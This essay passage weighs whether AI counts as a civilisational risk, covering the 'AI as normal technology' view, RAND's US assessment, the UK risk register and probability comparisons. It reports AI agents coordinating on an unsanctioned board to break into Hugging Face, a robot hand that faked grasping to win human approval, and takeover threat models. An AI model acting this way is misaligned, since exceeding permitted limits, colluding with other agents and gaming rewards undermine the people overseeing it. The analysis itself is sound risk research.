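Researchers also now have an actual case of AI agents acting together outside their permitted limits, which nobody had in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to extrapolate from one to the other as an epidemiologist might from a local outbreak to a pandemic.

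### A technology that spreads slowly

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the second argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, and they expect it to transform society over decades, as other general-purpose technologies did. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

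They divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the longer process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Different obstacles slow each stage. A model can be capable without being reliable enough to sell, and a test score may be a poor measure of how well it would do a job. AI can pass the bar exam, but most of a lawyer's work is unlike answering exam questions. Developers also can't learn how a product fails until people use it, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades.

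Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially in fields that are heavily regulated and already reliant on technology. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

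*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a 2025 talk at the World Bank, gives figures for the gap between access to AI and use of it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The slides estimate that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that people get a quarter more done in the hours when they use it. Similarly, in a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

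In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If so, institutions have time to adapt, and governments should aim for resilience, meaning the ability to absorb unpredicted shocks. On safety, they also claim that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They say the economic and safety arguments overlap little, so a reader can accept one without the other.

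The case against treating AI as a civilisational risk has to rest mainly on the safety argument. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms limits the harm AI can do through them, but it gives little protection against a system that does harm from its developer's own computers. The Hugging Face break-in came out of an evaluation, not a product that customers had slowly adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor could call an evaluation a form of deployment, but then deployment would no longer have to wait for slow institutions.

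The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because the thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they are predicting slow effects, not slow progress. By that reasoning, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count against their view.

Some of the sceptics' opponents concede much about AI's effects. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, responded to a listener who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it. He agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because AI would outdo them within five years, also seems to support the sceptics. Narayanan's slides show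 radiology projected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims now look weaker. They reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had been choosing its slower "thinking" models on a given day, nearly a year after release. Use jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, so a change in the product overcame a barrier that had looked like human inertia. "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful because AI systems have since beaten skilled human persuaders in experiments, though persuading people against their own interests is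 a narrower and harder task.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, matters more. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a November 2026 METR assessment, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself. The process still needs people, but "nowhere close" is no longer accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system cannot redesign its way past external bottlenecks such as laws, laboratories and supply chains. Narayanan was still making this argument in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*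 (2026).

A critic in *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow early effects don't settle the question, because a new kind of thing can also start slowly. Dan Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, makes a more damaging point. He says their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and social change more gradual than people alarmed about AI expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

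A belief in slow automation may give little reassurance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20%. That isn't a probability of catastrophe, but it shows that someone can expect slow progress in the normal course of events and still see a sizeable chance of something very abnormal within about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor described their own picture as the median outcome and did not attach probabilities to it. A median gives little information about the extreme outcomes that make up lists of civilisational risks.

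### Attention, money and power

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023. They objected to the statement's use of the word "priority". They accepted that recent progress might have made extinction by a rogue AI more likely, but argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other dangers from AI were much more urgent. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. Existing systems were also already causing harm, and could deepen inequality and help governments restrict freedom.

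Richards and colleagues develop the same objection by arguing that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and the public can attend to only so many dangers at once. Some measures against extinction would also interfere with other goals. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Richards and colleagues claim that work on extinction may crowd out work on present harms, but not the reverse. They call extinction by a superintelligent AI unlikely but "not an impossibility", and would still fund some research on low-probability extinction events.

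Richards and colleagues use asteroids to illustrate this argument about priority. An asteroid strike is a known existential risk, they write, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing one because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Oddly, this comparison implies that AI belongs beside asteroids if it is a real but improbable threat that deserves some research and not much public attention. But Richards and colleagues reject placing it beside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

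Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about the immediate harms.

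That is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them forget about bias or surveillance. It doesn't settle whether extinction fears crowd out other concerns in institutions, because a legislature that spends a month on one bill has less time for others, whereas a survey participant can express both worries. Sinha (2026) makes this complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writing that in September 2026 safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI. By Sinha's count, that has happened at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on large AI experiments. This is one observer's impression, and one of the two triggers Sinha names for the latest episode is the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI agents attacked a real company. Because that attack was itself a present harm,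 it is hard to say which present harm the resulting safety scare distracts from.

Experts do not clearly agree that the familiar harms are more likely than the exotic ones. Scribner reproduces MIT FutureTech and University of Queensland survey estimates of how likely AI is to cause various kinds of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Dangerous AI capabilities were rated most likely, at 21.5%, and false information least likely, at 12.8%. These figures do not rank all harms, since surveillance or biased software can do a great deal of damage without being catastrophic, but they weaken the claim that exotic dangers are always unlikely.

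The claim about urgency has weakened since 2023 for another reason. Lazar and colleagues believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They added that if the signatories thought otherwise, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres. Some prominent people now think it could be close. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano may well be wrong, but nobody can now dismiss the worry on the ground that the people who hold it think the danger is distant.

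The other half of the objection concerns who benefits. Lazar and colleagues warned that the rules AI leaders were asking for would strengthen those same leaders, who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Such criticism can be right about the leaders without showing that the danger is imaginary, since a company might exploit a real risk as readily as an imaginary one.

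Narayanan's slides contain a version of the objection that does bear on policy. Many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which Narayanan thinks would make society less resilient. Restricting who can have advanced AI would also make any shocks more sudden, because fewer people would have had time to adapt. This is a reply to Price, who put the heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the threat, because that burden is lighter if the response to a false alarm is itself dangerous. However, the objection applies mainly to measures such as licensing schemes that only the largest firms could satisfy, and hardly at all to funding independent safety research.

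### The limits of present methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, comes closest to denying that the danger is real. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, which he thinks does not give them a working model of the physical world or let them plan by simulating the results of their actions. If so, making them larger will not produce a machine capable of taking over.

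One of LeCun's own examples has turned out to be wrong. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. This doesn't refute his broader argument, since a system that can answer questions about a table may still be unable to clear it. But progress in AI has also undercut other confident claims about what it could not do. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models were easily fooled, made up falsehoods and sometimes failed at critical logical inferences. The first two complaints still have some force, but the third is hard to maintain about systems that prove famous theorems. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, superforecasters, who have proven records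 on short-range questions, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July of that year.

This record is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently names a ceiling, but it does not prove that there isn't one. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote in September that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence, and that scaling language models will not be nearly enough. Newport dismissed the laboratories' hope that AI will work out the missing steps itself as a science-fiction trope from the 1960s, the decade of Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. It is too early to say whether Newport is right about scaling, but the dismissal already looks too quick, since METR found two months later that AI is speeding up its own development.

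A machine may not need to meet LeCun's standard to be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had neither bodies nor the understanding of physics that LeCun thinks language models lack. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it.

LeCun's other reason for calm is that engineers will learn to make powerful AI safe as they build it. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one that scores lowest on a cost function. Part of that function is hard-wired so that training cannot change it, and he has since suggested building safety guardrails into such objectives. He has also compared demands to regulate superintelligence now to demands in 1925 for rules on transatlantic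 jet travel. Nobody could have made a jet safe then, because nobody had built one, and engineers made flying safe through decades of refinement.

Russell would object to the hard-wired objective, because he sees a capable machine with a fixed goal as the source of the danger. Safety would depend on whether the engineers wrote the guardrails correctly, including for situations they had never imagined. The comparison with aviation has a different weakness, since it relies on learning from one failure before the next. Investigators can do this with aircraft because they crash one at a time. The same method could work for AI if its failures also begin small, and the Hugging Face break-in was one that people can learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the lessons would carry over to the first system strong enough to defeat humanity. LeCun's optimism therefore depends on warnings arriving early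 enough and developers acting on them.

Christiano thinks that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Researchers can improve the odds by trying several. If three methods each had a 40% chance and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But real methods probably share weaknesses, for instance if a model can deceive all of them, and then the figure could be close to 40%. According to Patel, the remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. So Christiano and LeCun both expect much of the solution to emerge as AI is developed, but they disagree about how dangerous it is to start without it.

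LeCun's recent comparison of AI doom with nuclear war is milder than his reputation suggests. Scribner reports that LeCun considers any figure for p(doom) a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These views are compatible, since someone can be sure that one event is less likely than another without knowing the odds of either. But nuclear war is among the most serious risks on any list, and a threat can be much less likely and still qualify. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear holocaust had a 5% chance of happening this century and that AI doom were 50 times less likely. The chance of AI doom would then be one in 1,000, far above the usual estimates for a civilisation-ending asteroid over the same period. LeCun would need to defend a much stronger claim to keep AI off the list.

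## The view that AI mainly worsens other risks, and how governments list it

Some people who think AI is dangerous expect most of the harm to come through threats already on the list, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) says AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". People who hold this third position can agree with sceptics that AI is unlike an asteroid and still want governments to prepare for it.

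The US and UK governments both mostly treat AI in their official risk lists as something that affects other risks.

### The US assessment of 2024

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act made the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, responsible for assessing the most serious threats. At their request, RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed published research on AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

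For each threat, the team asked how the harm could arise, what its consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. It sorted the consequences into four kinds. Mortality is a rough count of deaths, from millions or fewer up to billions. Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems people depend on. Societal instability covers disruption of economies and governments. Reduced human capability, an idea taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is the loss of basic parts of a good life, such as health, relationships and control over one's surroundings.

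RAND looked beyond mortality because a disaster that killed fairly few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought organised society to a halt. Considering human capability matters particularly for AI, because a death toll would not reflect the permanent disempowerment of people who went on living in comfort.

The team chose not to rank the threats by probability, partly because the evidence is thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and mostly ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. The team thought even carefully structured expert surveys would probably fall short for risks as new as AI. It also thought the six threats arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

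RAND instead described the chain of events that could lead to each catastrophe, so that planners could see which links people understand and where they might break the chain. Its example is a severe solar storm that damages electricity grids. Planners can see that spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, would shorten the blackout, even if they don't know the exact odds of such a storm.

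This approach helps a government decide what to do about a threat, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide spending among threats. The U.S. Code requires separate likelihood estimates for specific threats only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible", which allowed RAND to give none for AI. The law also calls for expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. In its summary, RAND says it thinks the combined risk is rising but gives no figure.

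To help planners choose a response, the team charted the threats by the geographic reach of the harm and the quality of the evidence. A small asteroid would do regional damage that scientists understand well, so ordinary disaster planning can deal with it. Where the harm could be global and the evidence is poor, RAND recommends research and plans that would work tolerably well in many different futures. AI appears on the chart twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a broadly capable system whose aims do not match what people want.

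RAND considered the evidence good enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely for only two hazards, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It found no reliable way to estimate the potential for global catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. This weakens the sceptics' contrast between AI and proven hazards. The evidence is firmest for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but much of it shows how rarely they happen.

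### How AI could amplify other threats

Unlike an asteroid or a virus, AI has no physical effect of its own, so RAND compares it to pouring "gas on a fire". AI could make a catastrophe more likely by helping people who want to cause one or by failing at an important job.

A 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which RAND describes, shows the second kind of failure on a harmless scale. They trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, using a human observer's approval as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. A system with a more important job could fail in a similar way. For example, an AI told to maximise farm output might speed up deforestation if its goal left out the value of forests.

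Software can do harm without being clever. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in its new trading program. RAND thinks that whether such a disruption becomes a global catastrophe depends more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are than on any revolutionary ability of the AI. If so, some of the best protection against AI may come from people outside the field, such as the engineers who keep a power grid from failing all at once.

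RAND found "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's effects on other threats would lead to a global catastrophe within its 30-year horizon. It also found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen in that time, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. The team thought it unclear how a very capable system would cause a catastrophe even if people lost control of it. RAND reported surveys in which the median AI researcher gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but treated them as a record of what researchers believe.

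RAND warns that low confidence in an outcome does not mean the outcome is improbable, so "inadequate evidence" does not imply "low probability". Its treatment of climate change shows the difference. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, stresses that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk. One definition it cites would require the deaths of a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, and no published study had suggested that climate change could cause a single event on that scale. Scientists have studied the climate for decades, so their failure to find such a danger is informative. A failure to find evidence of catastrophe from AI is much less reassuring because, by RAND's account, AI has had little rigorous modelling.

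The RAND team also gives very little support for its judgement about a takeover. It cites one work on AI consciousness and another on whether the apparently sudden "emergent" abilities of language models are a mirage. But a system would not need to be conscious to take control, and abilities that grew gradually could still become dangerous within 30 years.

### Net risk

People build AI because they expect to benefit from it. RAND accounts for this by considering net risk, which is the risk that remains after counting the benefits of its source and any steps taken to reduce it. AI might, for instance, help researchers develop vaccines or help astronomers spot dangerous asteroids. RAND also applies net risk to climate change and pandemics, but finds it less relevant to asteroids and supervolcanoes, which offer society no inherent benefit.

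If the only benefit that counts is protection from other catastrophes, the idea can be written as a sum. Let *p* be the chance that some other threat causes a catastrophe without AI, and let *m* be the factor by which AI multiplies that chance. The factor is above 1 if AI makes the threat worse and below 1 if AI helps against it. Let *q* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by acting on its own. When all the probabilities are small, AI changes the total risk by roughly

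Σ(*m* − 1)*p* + *q*,

where the sum runs over all the other threats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pandemics are the only other threat and have a 3% chance of ending civilisation this century. If AI cuts that to 1% through faster vaccines but adds a 1% risk of its own, the total falls to about 2%. If AI's own risk is 4%, the total rises to about 5%, even though AI reduces pandemic risk by the same amount. A government would need real estimates of these risks to use the formula, but nobody can provide them with any confidence.

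Treating "AI" as a single thing to accept or refuse can also mislead. A program that designs vaccines or searches telescope images may not need to pursue long-term goals or run unsupervised, so a country could keep those benefits without building the systems that worry people most. This may not always be possible, since general-purpose models are also becoming good at research. But the useful comparison is usually between building the next, more capable system and keeping the current ones, because refusing the next system does not mean giving up the benefits already available.

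Net risk also helps explain why people disagree about pausing AI development, one of the options RAND lists, because a pause would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

### Prevention, recovery and events since 2024

The assessment separates measures that prevent a catastrophe from those that limit the damage or help people recover. The table gives examples for each threat and shows how RAND expected the risk to change over the following decade.

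| Threat | Expected trend | Prevention | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Increasing, by an unknown amount | Safer systems, human oversight, a pause in development | None listed |
| Asteroids and comets | Constant or decreasing | Deflection, largely untested | Evacuation |
| Nuclear war | Increasing | Arms control, lower international tension | Shelters, stocks of food and medicine |
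| Climate change | Increasing | Lower emissions | Relocation and other adaptation |
| Pandemics | Increasing | Vaccination, safer laboratories | Faster development of treatments |
| Supervolcanoes | Constant | No credible option | Warnings and evacuation |

Nobody can stop a supereruption, but governments can plan to evacuate people. For AI, there are several ideas for prevention, but RAND calls recovery planning "not applicable" because nobody knows what people would be recovering from. That seems too strong, since RAND argues elsewhere that civil defence, resilient communities and capable governments would help against many, and possibly all, of these threats. Food stocks, for example, would also be useful after a blackout caused by AI, although they would do little for people who had permanently lost control to a more capable system.

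Since 2024, researchers have gained some of the evidence the assessment lacked. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in documented AI agents coordinating outside their permitted limits. METR has also found that AI is accelerating its own development, and RAND had treated self-improvement as one way rapid progress might continue. Neither finding shows how a loss of control would turn into a global catastrophe, which was the team's question, but both are good reasons to revisit a 30-year judgement based on evidence from 2024.

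The U.S. Code required the first report by December 2023 and requires another every ten years, so the next is not due until December 2033. According to Pielke, the department published the first one around the start of November 2024, nearly a year late. A ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes, whose risk hardly changes in a decade, but it is far too slow for AI. The reporting requirement does not stop the department from producing another report sooner.

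The law also requires the department to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans, covering basic needs, relief and cooperation with local governments. That would help most after the kinds of disaster FEMA is already familiar with. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reports that the agency's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management in September as the "strategic coordination of emergency services" to keep people and property safe and essential work running. This definition concentrates on response, and RAND could list no response measures for AI. The prevention measures would mostly need people who understand the technology. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, urges the government to start rebuilding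 that expertise now.

### The UK's National Risk Register

Unlike RAND, the UK Government scores risks numerically. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score those risks.

The register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials place them on a grid with five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within five years, or within two years for malicious threats such as cyber attacks, which can change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy, essential services and international order. A pandemic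 from an unknown pathogen has the maximum impact score of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%. The planning scenario for this pandemic assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

AI has no position on this grid because the UK Government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning one that wears away the economy, security or way of life over many years. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections, are also chronic risks. An acute risk, by contrast, is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government said in the 2023 edition that it had left chronic risks out to make the register as usable as possible for emergency planners, and that it was setting up a separate process to assess them.

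That process produced the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* in July 2025, which covers 26 risks under seven themes. AI's use and capability is one of four entries on technology and cyber security. The other three are changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

Whenever the UK government updates its risk register, officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it. The view that AI mainly worsens other risks is therefore part of British procedure. For example, the government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out.

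Classifying AI as a chronic risk works well for slow or indirect harms, but poorly for a sudden loss of control. Officials already treat the gradual spread of drug resistance as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one. They could do the same for AI by keeping its gradual effects in the chronic analysis and adding a loss-of-control scenario to the register.

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, reproduces the reply from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister. Jarvis said that the government keeps all the risks under review so that the scenarios remain suitable for emergency planning. He added that the 2025 register called AI a chronic risk and that the analysis of chronic risks covered it. The UK Government's guide to the next edition,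 released in July, still describes AI as a chronic risk.

The government may still be studying the danger even though AI is absent from the grid. In a March answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government had set up the AI Security Institute to better understand risks from the most advanced systems. The register is also the public version of a classified document, and the UK Government says that it does not publish some highly sensitive conflict scenarios. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have privately assessed a loss of control over AI.

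### What the grid cannot show

The British grid is poorly suited to representing human extinction from any cause. A pandemic and a national power cut both receive the top impact score of 5, and an event that killed everyone in the country could score no higher. Officials also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, which leaves out the highly unlikely extremes that people who study existential risk are mostly interested in.

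Very rare events are just as hard to show on the grid. Its lowest likelihood band covers everything below a 0.2% chance over five years, or about one in 2,500 a year. RAND estimates the chance of a supereruption in five years at about one in 3,000, and the chance of an asteroid impact large enough for global devastation at about one in two million. Both would get the same likelihood score, although the supereruption is more than 600 times as likely.

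But if the people who fear AI are right about the odds, rarity cannot explain its absence. Toby Ord's estimate of about one in ten over a century, spread evenly, comes to roughly 0.5% over five years, which falls in the second-lowest band, between 0.2% and 1%. Christiano's "coin flip" within three years, if development continues at full speed, would fall in the highest. An official could use either figure to place AI on the grid, but would first have to find the figure credible and the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

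The register can't settle that question, because its purpose is to help hospitals, businesses and local authorities prepare. They can plan for staff absences in a pandemic, but they could do little about a superintelligence that might overpower the state. Leaving AI off the grid may therefore be sensible for those readers even if the risk is large.

### AI acting on its own

The obvious objection to the third position is that it leaves out the case that worries people most, a misaligned system that resists correction and could cause a catastrophe on its own. Calling AI an amplifier emphasises the earlier formula's *m*, AI's effect on other threats, over *q*, the risk from AI itself. If other threats are fairly unlikely, even a large multiplier may add less risk than a modest *q*. For example, doubling a 0.5% risk adds half a percentage point, while a 3% chance of an AI takeover adds three.

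People who prefer the word "amplifier" can answer with Benthall's point that the direct hazard would still be something like a pathogen or a weapon, which people can defend against without knowing who or what is behind it. A company that refuses to make dangerous DNA for a terrorist can also refuse to make it for an AI system. This is a strong practical argument because it justifies measures worth taking even if AI never tried to take over.

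However, these defences cover only some of the ways people could lose control. A capable system could look for the weakest defence, and it might not need a weapon if people had already handed important decisions to it. RAND includes the "disempowerment of human decisionmaking" among the slow-moving existing risks that AI could amplify. If AI taking power from people counts as amplifying an existing risk, the claim that AI is mainly an amplifier becomes almost impossible to refute.

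Describing AI as an amplifier fits much of the harm that people can already observe, and it is a good reason to strengthen other defences. The claim that AI "mainly" worsens other risks needs more support, because it implies that AI's effects on other threats matter more than what AI might do by itself, and RAND could not estimate the likelihood of either. The Federation of American Scientists is more careful, saying that AI "doesn't simply" introduce a new category of risk, which leaves open the possibility that it does this too.

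The choice of words could also affect who takes responsibility. If AI appears only as a factor in dozens of other entries, the officials who handle cyber attacks or pandemics will each consider its effect on their own risk, but none of them has to consider whether people could still shut an AI system down. RAND avoided this gap on its chart by giving AI two entries, one for its effects on existing risks and one for unaligned AI. The British register has a precedent for separate entries. It lists the failure of water infrastructure as one risk, and this year the UK Government added another for a cyber attack on that infrastructure.

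## Whether the probabilities can be compared

RAND declined to rank its six threats by probability, but other people have estimated odds for all of them. An estimated one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe is 10,000 times as high as a one-in-100,000 chance of a devastating asteroid impact this century. Whether that makes AI 10,000 times as dangerous depends on how people arrived at the two figures and what kind of disaster each one covers.

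### Asteroids

Large impacts are too rare to count directly, so astronomers estimate their frequency from smaller ones. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and craters preserve evidence of bigger ones. Impacts become rarer fairly regularly as the objects get larger, so they can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen hit Earth. RAND gives the results as return periods, the average time between impacts. An object about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly every 100 years. One of 300 metres, which could devastate a country, arrives every 100,000 years, and one of 3 kilometres, which would do damage worldwide, arrives every 10 million years.

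If impacts happen at random with an average gap of *T* years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − exp(−100/*T*). For a 3-kilometre object that comes to 1 in 100,000, and for a 300-metre object to 1 in 1,000. For a 30-metre object it is about 63%, not 100%, because some centuries have two such impacts and others have none.

Even these figures are rough. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate of one impact every 6 million years by objects at least 5 kilometres across. Larger asteroids must be rarer, yet this rate is higher than RAND's for asteroids of 3 kilometres, so the two estimates cannot both be right. The disagreement is still small compared with the disagreements about AI.

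Researchers also need to know how large an asteroid impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain that researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and basic physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The risk estimate therefore combines a count of past impacts with a theory of what a larger one would do.

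A return period is an average over millions of years, but telescopes can provide information about this century. Astronomers have found more than nine in ten of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. The risk this century therefore comes from objects they have not found, including comets, and is lower than the long-run average.

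Observation can quickly settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and found that it might hit Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact rose to about 3% in February 2025, then fell almost to zero within a week.

The rise was a normal effect of better data, though it looked alarming. Astronomers calculate a band of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that band that Earth takes up. If the band is 100 Earth-widths long and includes Earth, the chance is about 1%. If new observations shorten the band to 30 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. If they shorten it again and Earth is now outside, the chance falls to zero. Anyone with the same observations would get much the same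 answer at each stage, which is not true of any estimate for AI.

### Supereruptions and pandemics

RAND puts the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one every 15,000 years. Over a century that is about 1 in 150, far higher than the chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid. But it is the chance that the eruption happens, and the chance that an eruption ends civilisation is smaller:

P(civilisation ends) = P(eruption) × P(civilisation ends, given an eruption).

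Geology gives only a rough estimate of the first factor, how often eruptions of this size occur. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published return periods, 17,000 years and 1.1 million years. The second factor, the chance that such an eruption kills everyone, is harder to estimate. At RAND's rate, about 13 supereruptions have happened in the past 200,000 years, and humans survived all of them. If each had carried a 16% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 13 would have been only about 10%, so the true risk per eruption is probably below 16%. The largest eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

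However, those survivors were hunter-gatherers. The most recent supereruption was more than 25,000 years ago, before farming began, so nobody knows how a civilisation that depends on harvests would cope. If one supereruption in ten would end civilisation, the risk is about 1 in 1,500 per century. If one in 100 would, the risk is about 1 in 15,000. Choosing between those figures takes judgement, even though the hazard has a long physical record.

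For natural pandemics, the record is shorter but more relevant, because it includes large societies. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. In a 2022 tournament, teams estimated the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. According to Bridget Williams, who reported the results on biological risk, most teams took a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates, because vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance have improved since the worst epidemics. They disagreed about how many centuries to count, and about whether epidemics such as smallpox in the Americas, which struck people with no immunity, are a good guide to a connected world.

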